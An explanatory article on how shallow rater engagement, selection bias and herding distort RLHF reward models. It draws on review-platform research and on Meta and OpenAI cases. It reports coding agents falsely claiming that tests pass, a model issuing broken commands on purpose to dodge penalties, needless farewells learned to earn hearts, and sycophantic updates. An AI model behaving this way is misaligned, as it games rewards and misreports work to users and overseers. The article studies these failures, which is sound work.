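# Feedback from people who never fully engaged with an AI's output, and what it does to reward models

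## How ratings train a model, and what engaging with an output means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or score outputs, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The people whose judgements are used, called raters, include paid annotators who compare outputs all day and ordinary users who press a thumbs-up under a reply.

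Raters differ in how much of an output they examine before judging it. One runs the code, another reads only the first paragraph, and a third taps the heart button while the text is still appearing. The standard training method uses only the ratings, so all three raters have the same influence on the model.

### Two replies to one request

A developer asks a coding model to fix a bug and gets two replies. Both contain the same fix, which leaves one of the project's tests still failing. Reply A is polished, with headings, a confident summary and the line "All tests pass." Reply B is a few plain sentences, one of which names the failing test. B is better because it tells the developer what remains to be done. But A's false claim looks the same as a true one, so someone has to run the tests or open the record of the test run to find out that it is false.

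In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at how often replies like A occur in real sessions with coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. They annotated 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3% of those overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error.

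Other evidence points to a lower rate. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a trial of 14 agent set-ups on small repositories, each with a shortcut that makes the work look finished. In 12 runs, most set-ups never passed off the shortcut as a finished job, and two products did so twice. That count covers one kind of false report on short artificial tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every unsupported claim in working sessions, so both results can be right. Newer models also seem to do better. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a harder test in its June 2026 system card, the report it publishes with a new model. It chose transcripts of coding work that had problems such as failing tests, and in which the model had misled the user about the work, then asked other models to summarize them. Earlier Claude models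 gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, and the two newest models in the comparison did so far less often. Replies like A have become rarer, at least from some developers, but they still occur, and how raters judge them affects whether training removes them or brings them back.

### From a choice to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model on example questions and answers until it can follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which records which of two outputs a rater chose or how a rater scored one output, and train a reward model on it. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number. In the last step, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them,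 and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. No rater has to see the replies in that final step, because the reward model scores them in the raters' place.

The link between choices and scores is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

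P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies. Suppose the polished reply scores 2 and the plain one scores 1. The difference is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose the polished reply. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

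Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from choices. Each recorded choice carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. A vote for A widens the gap between the scores with a force of 0.27, the probability that the model gave to B, and a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. The two forces balance when 73% of the votes go to A. For a single pair with many votes, the fitted gap is therefore the vote share on another scale. If A gets 73% of the votes, the gap is 1. An even split gives 0, and 27% gives −1.

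This calculation doesn't include raters' reasons for their votes, so a rater who ran the tests and a rater who liked the headings each contribute one vote. A reply can also win without being good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong.

In the final step, an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its replies, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Those scores depend on the raters' votes. If a confident line about passing tests raises the score whether or not the tests passed, the model will tend to write that line more often, including for requests that no rater ever saw. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the recorded pairs, but the result still depends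 on the raters' choices.

### Where human judgement enters in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two other sources of reward alongside it. One is an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. The other is a rubric, a list of written criteria that an AI grader uses to mark each reply. According to Lambert, automatic checks raise performance where answers are verifiable, while preference training mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify.

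Human choices still go into current models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Lambert notes that people outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI graders. Ordinary users contribute too. The makers of the code editor Cursor turn users' responses to their coding model, Composer, into rewards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours.

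Automatic tests can't settle the coding example without raters, because replies A and B contain the same repair and a test suite gives both the same mark. The replies differ in the information they give the developer, which a person or an AI grader has to judge. Yang and colleagues warn that a grader who gives credit for claims of success may reward the report rather than the work. They cite earlier findings that AI graders, too, can rely on confident closing language.

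### Five levels of engagement depth

Engagement depth is how much a rater did with an output before judging it. It has little to do with time, since a rater can leave a reply open for an hour without reading it or run a test in ten seconds. Most cases fall into one of five levels.

| Level | What the rater did | What the rater can know about A and B | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glanced | Saw the output without reading its sentences | A is longer and better laid out | Almost all of the content |
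| Skimmed | Read parts, such as headings and the summary | A announces success; B perhaps mentions a problem | Whether the details bear out the summary |
| Read | Read the whole output | The repairs match and the test reports conflict | Which test report is true |
| Checked | Compared at least one claim with evidence beyond the reply's own wording | One test fails, so A's line is false | Anything outside the scope of the check |
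| Used | Put the output to its purpose and saw the result | Whether the repair works in the developer's own program | Faults that have yet to appear |

At the first two levels, a rater can judge by little except surface cues, the features visible without checking, which are length, confidence, layout and flattery. These all favour A. The only cue that might favour B is its mention of the failure, which a skimming rater may not notice. The mention can even count against B, because a reply that mentions a problem looks worse than one that doesn't.

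Raters can read a reply in full and still miss its mistakes. A rater who compares the two replies line by line will see that they disagree about the same code, which is a good reason to run the tests, but a user who received only reply A has no second report to compare it with. Expertise helps somewhat, because a rater who already knows the answer to a question can catch a mistake by reading that others could find only by checking. It is little help in judging whether a test passed on a particular machine.

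Checking an output can miss faults that appear only in use. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and ran a start-up test that used a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. A rater who repeated the agent's test would have confirmed the agent's claim.

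People also don't always go through the levels in order, because they run code they have never read. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of how they judged a piece of AI-written code. Of these, 52.8% described running it, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by someone else. Running code once to see whether it works is a limited check, and it becomes use only when people rely on the output in their work. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably linked to the methods they described, so asking raters how sure they are is a poor way to find out what they did. The volume of code also pushes people towards shallower checks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code.

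A user reaction, meaning an unprompted signal such as a thumbs-up or a heart, can come from any of the five levels and looks the same from each. Some developers look for traces of use instead. Jackson and colleagues track whether the agent's edits persist in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. An edit that persists is better evidence than a heart, although it may also persist because nobody looked at it again.

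### The comparison with consumer reviews

Online shops have a similar problem because they collect short reviews from people they cannot observe. A five-star review may come from someone who has owned the product for a year or someone who has just opened the box.

A product's average star rating covers only the buyers who left a review. If the buyers who didn't were more or less satisfied, the average is wrong about buyers as a whole. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises because people who give feedback differ from those who don't. Thumbs-up data are open to it too, since a user who closes the window leaves no vote. Shops also tend to display existing ratings, and a new reviewer may drift towards them. This drift towards judgements already seen is called herding, and it can affect any rater who sees earlier votes on an output. Many shops try to improve the quality of reviews by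 marking those from people with a purchase on record. For AI outputs, the counterpart would be proof of checking, a record showing that the rater tested the output, such as a test run or an opened source.

The comparison with product reviews fails in several ways. The most serious is that a label changes the model that writes the next output, whereas a review leaves the product unchanged and informs other buyers, who can discount a shallow one. The model adapts to its raters and to any gap in how developers count their responses. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. In a milder case, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which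 became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments acting together and says that user feedback likely amplified it. This is the company's own interpretation, and it did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

Paid annotators also differ from reviewers in that they must answer. A shopper with no opinion about a kettle writes nothing, but an annotator with no opinion about two replies still has to submit a rating. Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no middle, which rules out a tie. Lambert writes that developers then reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a choice made with no real preference was recorded the same way as a firm one. Forced opinions are therefore mainly a problem with paid labels, while missing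 feedback mainly affects data from user reactions.

Proof of purchase is also limited, because it shows only that the reviewer had access to the product. A buyer can review a tent without ever taking it out of its bag. Annotators always have access, because the labelling software shows them both replies, so a badge like the one shops use would appear on every label and would not distinguish between raters. A useful record has to show that the rater did something with the output, and even a logged test run doesn't show whether the rater looked at the result before choosing.

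## Find out who reacts and who stays silent

Ordinary users, unlike paid annotators, choose whether to react, and very few do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Training on those hearts requires knowing how much they depend on the reply and how much on the user and the circumstances. Researchers studying consumer reviews have worked on this problem for longer, and one of them had access to the opinions of people who never posted a review.

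### Why star ratings pile up at the ends

On most shopping sites, five-star ratings are the most common, a smaller group of buyers gives one star, and few people choose anything in between, so a bar chart of the ratings looks like the letter J. *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (Hu, Zhang and Pavlou, 2009) reports this shape even among products that average around three stars, and among products with more than 2,000 reviews, so small samples don't explain it. When everyone in an experiment had to rate the same music CD, the ratings formed a single hump, which suggests that the J shape depends a good deal on who decides to rate.

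Selection happens at two points. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so buyers are more favorable than the general public. Buyers with strong opinions then post reviews more often than buyers who thought the product was all right. The choice to buy can explain a surplus of five-star ratings but not the one-star ratings, because few people buy something they expect to hate. Chatbot feedback is subject to both kinds of selection. People who gave up on the chatbot no longer vote, and among those who stayed, the ones with strong feelings are more likely to vote.

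Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings clustered at the extremes on most of them. The clustering varied with how selective a platform's customers were about what they reviewed, and it made the ratings less informative. Columbia Business School reports the researchers' advice to look at the number of reviews more than at the ratings. That advice doesn't transfer well to likes on a chatbot's replies, because a product's review count partly reflects how many people bought it, whereas nobody chooses a reply before receiving it.

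### What changes when a company asks

Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, directly measured which hotel guests post reviews and which stay silent. A group with more than 4,000 hotels sent guests a private satisfaction survey with scores from 1 to 10. From 2014 it also invited about a quarter of those who completed it, picked at random, to post a public review. Karaman could therefore see what 389,789 guests thought of their stay, whether or not they posted a review.

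Among guests the hotel group had not invited, those with private scores of 4 or less made up 5% of survey takers but 10% of reviewers. Guests who gave 7 or 8 made up 30% of the customer base and posted at 0.5 to 0.6 times the average rate. The coefficients of Karaman's statistical model imply the following chances of posting.

| Private score | Posted without an invitation | Posted after an invitation |
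|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

The unhappiest guests were more than six times as likely as lukewarm guests to post a review without an invitation, but only 1.6 times as likely with one. With invitations, the mix of reviewers was much closer to the mix of guests. Karaman measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and it fell from 0.078 to 0.016.

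But the average rating hardly moved. For a typical hotel, guests' private scores averaged 4.41 on a five-star scale. In Karaman's simulation, the public average was 4.49 if the hotel invited nobody and 4.51 if it invited everyone. Without invitations, extra complaints partly cancel extra praise. Invitations remove most of the extra complaints, but delighted guests, the largest group, still post about 20% more than their share. A developer who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the invitations had changed nothing.

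Karaman's baseline has its own selection problem. Only about 2% of the guests who received the survey completed it, and all the guests in the data were loyalty programme members. Those who completed the survey had also just agreed to one request, which makes people more likely to agree to a second, so a chatbot company shouldn't expect 60% of its users to answer.

An older comparison by researchers at Northwestern University found a larger gap in average ratings. PowerReviews' *Self Motivated Versus Prompted Reviews* (2015) reports their analysis of 65,000 reviews from buyers who were asked by email and 57,000 from people who came to the site unprompted. The prompted reviews averaged 4.34 stars and the unprompted ones 3.89. The unprompted reviews were also longer, at 376 characters against 203. PowerReviews, which collects reviews for retailers, commissioned the study, and the requests were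 not assigned at random. Some of the unprompted reviewers had bought in a store or received the product as a gift. According to the Medill Spiegel Research Center's *Self Motivated vs. Prompted Reviews*, unprompted reviewers could also see the existing average rating as they wrote, while the emailed buyers went to a page that showed no other reviews. The 0.45-star gap therefore reflects differences in who the reviewers were and what they had seen, as well as the effect of asking. Karaman's random invitations give a better estimate of that effect.

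### Eight likes against sixteen

Differences in reaction rates can reverse the ranking of two kinds of reply. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 plain, correct replies and 1,000 flattering, flawed ones. Users approve of 800 of the plain replies and 400 of the flattering ones. Only users who approve click like, and they do so for 1% of the plain replies and 4% of the flattering ones, perhaps because people tend to respond warmly to flattery.

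| | Plain and correct | Flattering and flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who approve | 800 | 400 |
| Share of approving users who click like | 1% | 4% |
| Likes | 8 | 16 |
| Likes divided by that share | 800 | 400 |

A reward model trained to predict likes would learn that flattering, flawed replies get a like 1.6% of the time and plain, correct ones 0.8%. If its score is the log odds of a like, the flattering replies lead by 0.70. If the same model were trained on approval instead, the plain replies would lead by 1.79. More data of the same kind won't help, because with a million replies of each kind, the flattering ones would get about 16,000 likes and the plain ones about 8,000, which would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong ranking.

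The last row of the table shows the correction, which counts each like on a plain reply as 100 approving users and each like on a flattering reply as 25. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting because it weights each response in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed.

The developer sees only the 8 and the 16. Eight likes could come from 800 approving users who click 1% of the time, 400 who click 2% or 100 who click 8%. The count is the product of two unknowns, the number of approving users and how often they click, and collecting more likes only makes the estimate of that product more precise. A thumbs-down button doesn't solve the problem, because it adds a second count but also a new unknown, the share of dissatisfied users who press it.

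### Asking a random sample

To find the missing number, the developer picks 200 recipients of each kind of reply at random, whether or not they reacted, and asks each one whether the reply did what they needed. If everyone answers, about 160 recipients of plain replies and 80 of flattering ones will say yes, which puts approval at 80% and 40%, with margins of error of about 6 and 7 percentage points. Dividing the like rates of 0.8% and 1.6% by these figures gives reaction rates of 1% and 4% among satisfied recipients.

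The developer can then apply those rates to likes on similar replies that the survey didn't cover. But the weights magnify chance variation. Luck could easily turn 8 likes into 5 or 11, which would change the corrected estimate to 500 or 1,100. Each rate also applies to only one kind of reply, so the developer has to sort replies by the features that affect clicking, which may include tone, task, language and position in the conversation.

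Some people also don't answer real surveys. If half of the approving users answer and only 30% of the others do, approval of the flawed replies appears to be 53% instead of 40%, and approval of the correct ones 87% instead of 80%. The correct replies still rank higher because each group's response rate is the same for both kinds of reply. If flattery also makes satisfied users more likely to answer, the order can reverse again. A short question with a high response rate is therefore more useful than a long one that few people finish.

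Who answers also depends on when and where people are asked. Bayerl and colleagues (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, found that requests sent at weekends bring in more negative reviews, mainly because different people respond. A developer should therefore spread requests over the week. *The Platform Matters*, a study of hotel reviews, found less non-response bias among TripAdvisor users, but also that guests with negative survey answers posted more positive ratings there. Weights estimated in one product may therefore be wrong in another.

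Asking can also change the feedback that people volunteer. In *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a programme that TripAdvisor launched in 2012 to let hotels ask guests for reviews. According to HKUST (2025), Wang's university in Hong Kong, the programme raised the total number of reviews, but guests wrote fewer unprompted ones, and the content became more general. An earlier summary, HKUST (2024), adds that reviews became shorter. Karaman found a related effect across websites. After randomly chosen hotels invited reviews for a seven-day trial, their one-star reviews on TripAdvisor fell by 48% relative to other hotels, apparently because guests had already complained on the hotel's own site. That estimate is imprecise, and no other star level changed significantly. A survey inside a chatbot might likewise draw complaints away from the thumbs-down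 button, so the developer should check whether reaction rates change once the survey starts.

Paying the silent majority of users for feedback does not reliably solve the problem. Fradkin and Holtz (2023), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, studied a field experiment on Airbnb and found that incentivised reviews did not improve the quality of transactions. On some measures, they led to worse matches between guests and listings. A developer can get the approval rates from a small random sample for less than it would cost to pay everyone to react.

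### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on voluntary reactions from users of Meta AI, who can press and hold a message and choose a heart. The team chose hearts over thumbs after comparing how each related to retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A first-day heart rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. More thumbs-down reactions were associated with lower odds. The comparison controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but it is still a correlation. People who like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back, whatever the quality of any single reply.

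The team then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a message would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages naturally got one, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million to give the model more positive examples. Collecting those 100,000 hearts at the natural rate takes about 100 million messages. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so a satisfied user who said nothing produced the same label as an annoyed one. Adding positives makes training easier but doesn't correct for who chooses to react. It multiplies the odds of a heart by roughly 111 for every kind of reply, so their ranking doesn't change.

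Meta has evidence that the signal is useful. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions in Meta's live tests. Meta can therefore estimate before a release whether users will give more hearts or fewer, which helps because hearts are so rare. The team also tested whether single yes-or-no labels can replace side-by-side comparisons. They took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random and lost only 3% in accuracy. This supports using single labels, but it doesn't test the effect of self-selection, because the researchers, not the raters, decided which labels to keep.

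A high correlation with hearts also doesn't make hearts a measure of quality. P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering the training data for unsafe examples helped only marginally, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct for this.

For the main experiment, the team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' choices and weighted 0.7, and a safety reward model weighted 0.3. They differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Training used best-of-n selection with n set to 4, which means generating four replies to each prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Users then got one of the three versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

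| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since the baseline rate was 0.1%, the 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The moderate version gained about 97, with a 95% interval from 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one user may send many.

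Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because the zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.25 gap in helpfulness score between the baseline and the aggressive version translates to roughly a 56% predicted chance that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both trained versions, and the heavier weight did not increase them further.

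The aggressive version also began to say goodbye for no reason. It overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it replied with farewells turn after turn. It learned to do this because users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a farewell would be rewarded only when the user had reason to expect one.

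### Four biases in thumbs-up models

Another Meta team had similar trouble with thumbs-up feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained small models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up, or whether the user would continue the conversation. In a small study, the thumbs-up model largely agreed with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. The team still judged the thumbs-up model unsuitable as a direct reward because they had found four biases.

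Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and to click it on the final answer, so the reward model trained on thumbs-ups favoured wordy answers over questions. Thumbs-ups also collected at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes, which taught the reward model to favour flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could predict reactions from the activity without assessing the reply. Finally, it gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest message.

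Timing biases do the most direct harm when a model chooses between two replies, because they favour a long answer or a farewell over a useful question. The activity and the earlier mood are the same for every candidate reply to a given message, so they should distort that choice less. But they still let the reward model predict reactions well while learning little about the replies, and a developer who checks only its accuracy on mixed conversations could miss this.

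Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. They used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation as extra scores for ranking candidate replies to include in a training set. They also limited how strongly training could optimize for these scores by keeping the new version's win rate over the old one, as scored by a reward model, below 70%.

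Nie and colleagues had seen the effect of too much optimization pressure in version 12. On traffic from real users, a reward model scored that version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, how regularly people used the characters hardly changed, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting of the preference reward model. Although this isn't evidence against thumbs-ups in particular, they cite it as a reason for restricting the use of user reactions. The caution makes sense, because a noisier reward model with known biases gives training more errors to exploit than one built on curated comparisons. The team then set a limit of 65% and a target of 60% for preference scores, and the next three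 versions did better.

### OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update

Nie and colleagues connect the ending bias to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Each change in the update, including the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

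The update generally did well on OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. OpenAI has since added such a test and committed to blocking launches over concerns of this kind, even when the numbers look good.

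OpenAI's user trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs are a poor check on a model trained to earn them, because if users tend to reward agreeable replies, the training reward and the trial result both rise. Meta's hearts experiment had a better safeguard. Its helpfulness score came from annotators who had to judge every reply they saw, and that score fell while hearts rose. Meta also changed only one weight between versions, so its results show the effect of the reaction signal more clearly than OpenAI's account, which covers several simultaneous changes.

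### Separating selection from flattery

Likes can favour bad replies because of who clicks or because of what users believe, and the remedies differ. Under selection, users' opinions may be sound, but some opinions lead to a click more often than others. Under flattery, the opinions themselves are off, and users approve of a reply because it praised them or agreed with them. The example above separates the two by simple multiplication:

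likes ratio = approval ratio × reaction-rate ratio

16/8 = (400/800) × (4%/1%) = 0.5 × 4

Users approved of the flawed replies half as often, but those who approved were four times as likely to click. The wrong ranking comes entirely from this difference in reaction rates, so a random survey corrects it. If flattery had won over 900 users instead of 400, the flawed replies would collect 36 likes, and dividing by the 4% reaction rate would correctly give 900. Even a perfect survey would then rank them above the correct replies, because it measures approval, which flattery has raised. Someone would have to check the replies themselves to find the fault.

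Selection explains the surplus farewells in Meta's experiment well. Users give hearts when they leave, and a random sample of users probably wouldn't praise a chatbot for answering gibberish with a goodbye. Selection also explains the shortage of clarifying questions, since people wait for the answer before they click. It is less clear whether it explains the low scores for proper refusals. Some users may accept a refusal but see no reason to reward it, while others resent it, and that resentment would also show up in a survey. The more cheerful tone could have raised hearts by pleasing more people or by making the same number of pleased people more likely to click, and heart counts can't distinguish between these.

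The GPT-4o case is also unresolved. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which fits either explanation. If users also preferred the new model in side-by-side comparisons, flattery probably changed their opinions, because a comparison doesn't depend on whether users feel like thanking the model. OpenAI's account includes no separate figures for those comparisons.

A developer can measure how much flattery increases approval and how much it just makes users more likely to click, using an experiment that none of these companies describes. It sends the same answers to two random groups of users, adds a flattering line for one group, counts the likes and surveys a random sample of each group. Suppose the line raises likes from 8 to 24 per 1,000 replies and approvals from 800 to 880. Likes have tripled, but approvals have grown only by a factor of 1.1, so the remaining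 factor of about 2.7 comes from users being more likely to click. Reweighting can remove this larger effect. The 80 extra approvals come from the flattery, since the answers were otherwise identical, and no sampling method will remove them.

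## Keep each rater's judgement independent

A random survey corrects for bias in who chooses to react, but not for raters copying one another. Earlier votes, a model's name or a suggested label can sway a rater, and someone who has barely read the output has the most reason to rely on these cues.

### One planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested herding on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments either to get a false first vote or to be left alone. According to MIT News, the next reader was 32% more likely to approve of a comment with a planted up-vote than of an untouched one, and the comment's final rating averaged 25% higher. Because the assignment was random, the comments' quality can't explain these differences.

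Planted down-votes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some readers followed a planted down-vote and others corrected it with an up-vote, so the two responses cancelled out. Early votes on this site therefore inflated ratings more than they depressed them. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI outputs. Herding appeared in politics, culture and business but not in economics, IT or general news, and the sociologist Duncan Watts asked whether the positive bias was specific to the site.

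Taylor also reports little evidence that the planted votes attracted a different kind of voter. The planted votes changed how the same groups of people voted, so reweighting by reaction rate would not remove the bias.

Herding can also make the outcome depend on chance. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) gave 14,341 people 48 unknown songs to listen to, rate and download. Some people saw only the names of songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", each with about 700 people, and saw how often others in their world had downloaded each song. In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among people who chose alone, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew when the site sorted songs by popularity. The best songs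 rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The winners in any one world would have looked like a clear consensus, and only comparing worlds revealed how much luck had contributed. A developer who collects one set of labels sees a single world, so they can't make that comparison. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, reversed the songs' true popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

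Lee, Hosanagar and Tan (2015), in *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?*, looked for herding in ordinary film ratings. An early draft used 30,628 ratings of 17 films on the website Flixster, in order of arrival. In one model, each extra point in the crowd's average rating roughly tripled the odds that the next user would give the film 10 out of 10. Part of that reflects quality, because good films earn high ratings from everyone. When the researchers compared consecutive raters of the same film, which removes the influence of the film's fixed features, the effect shrank slightly but remained. The results in the final version were more mixed. Later ratings moved toward or away from the crowd's, depending on how popular the film was, but always moved toward friends' ratings. The study had no random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the planted votes.

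### Why skimming raters follow

People may copy others out of laziness or a wish to fit in, but copying can also be sensible. In 1992, Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed this with the theory of informational cascades, in which people ignore their own information because earlier choices are better evidence.

Suppose two replies are equally likely to be the better one. A rater who skims them picks the better one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A visible cue, such as someone else's vote, is right 70% of the time, or 2.33 to 1, and its errors are unrelated to the rater's. When the two disagree, the odds favour the cue by 2.33/1.5, or 1.56 to 1, so the rater should follow it and will be right in 61% of those cases. A rater who checks the replies and is right 85% of the time has odds of 5.67 to 1. That rater should ignore the cue, because their own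 judgement is right in 71% of disagreements.

Copying the cue makes a skimming rater's labels more accurate but gives the developer no new information. If five skimming raters all follow the cue, their verdict is right 70% of the time, the same as the cue alone. If the developer hides the cue, a majority of the five is right 68% of the time, but the developer can then add the cue back as two votes, which raises the accuracy to 74%. Independence helps more as the number of raters grows. A majority of 25 independent skimming raters is right 85% of the time, while 25 who copy the cue are still right only 70% of the time.

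A cascade can also start without any outside cue. Suppose skimming raters, each right 60% of the time, vote in turn, see all earlier votes and trust their own impression when the evidence is tied. If the first two choose the same reply, the third should choose it too, whatever their own impression, and so should everyone after that. The first two are both wrong 16% of the time and both right 36% of the time. If they split, the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the worse reply in 16/(16 + 36), or 31%, of cases, however many raters follow. If every rater checks and is right 85% of the time, that figure falls to 3%.

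One rater who checks the output can break a cascade among raters who skim. Only the first two votes in the cascade carry information, and together they give odds of 2.25 to 1, while the checker's own judgement gives odds of 5.67 to 1. But the checker has to know that the others skimmed, and a vote count doesn't show that.

Field evidence gives the theory some support. *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (Sunder, Kim and Yorkston, 2019) analysed about two million observations from 44,108 board gamers and found that the crowd influenced the average rater more than friends did. Experienced raters discounted the crowd, as the theory predicts for people with better information of their own, but they still followed their friends. Experience with board games is only a rough stand-in for how deeply a rater engaged. The theory also doesn't explain why readers of the news site corrected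 planted down-votes.

### What agreement can hide

Developers who see raters agree may conclude that the labels are sound. But raters also agree when they make the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a number of raters, n, into the number of independent raters who would give an equally precise average:

effective raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same ones. Five raters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent raters. At that correlation, even a thousand raters would be equivalent to no more than two independent raters.

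The table compares three groups of five, assuming that everyone in a group is equally accurate.

| Group | Each rater is right | Error correlation | Two raters agree | Effective raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming, independent | 60% | 0 | 52% | 5 |
| Skimming, sharing cues | 60% | 0.5 | 76% | 1.7 |
| Checking, independent | 85% | 0 | 74.5% | 5 |

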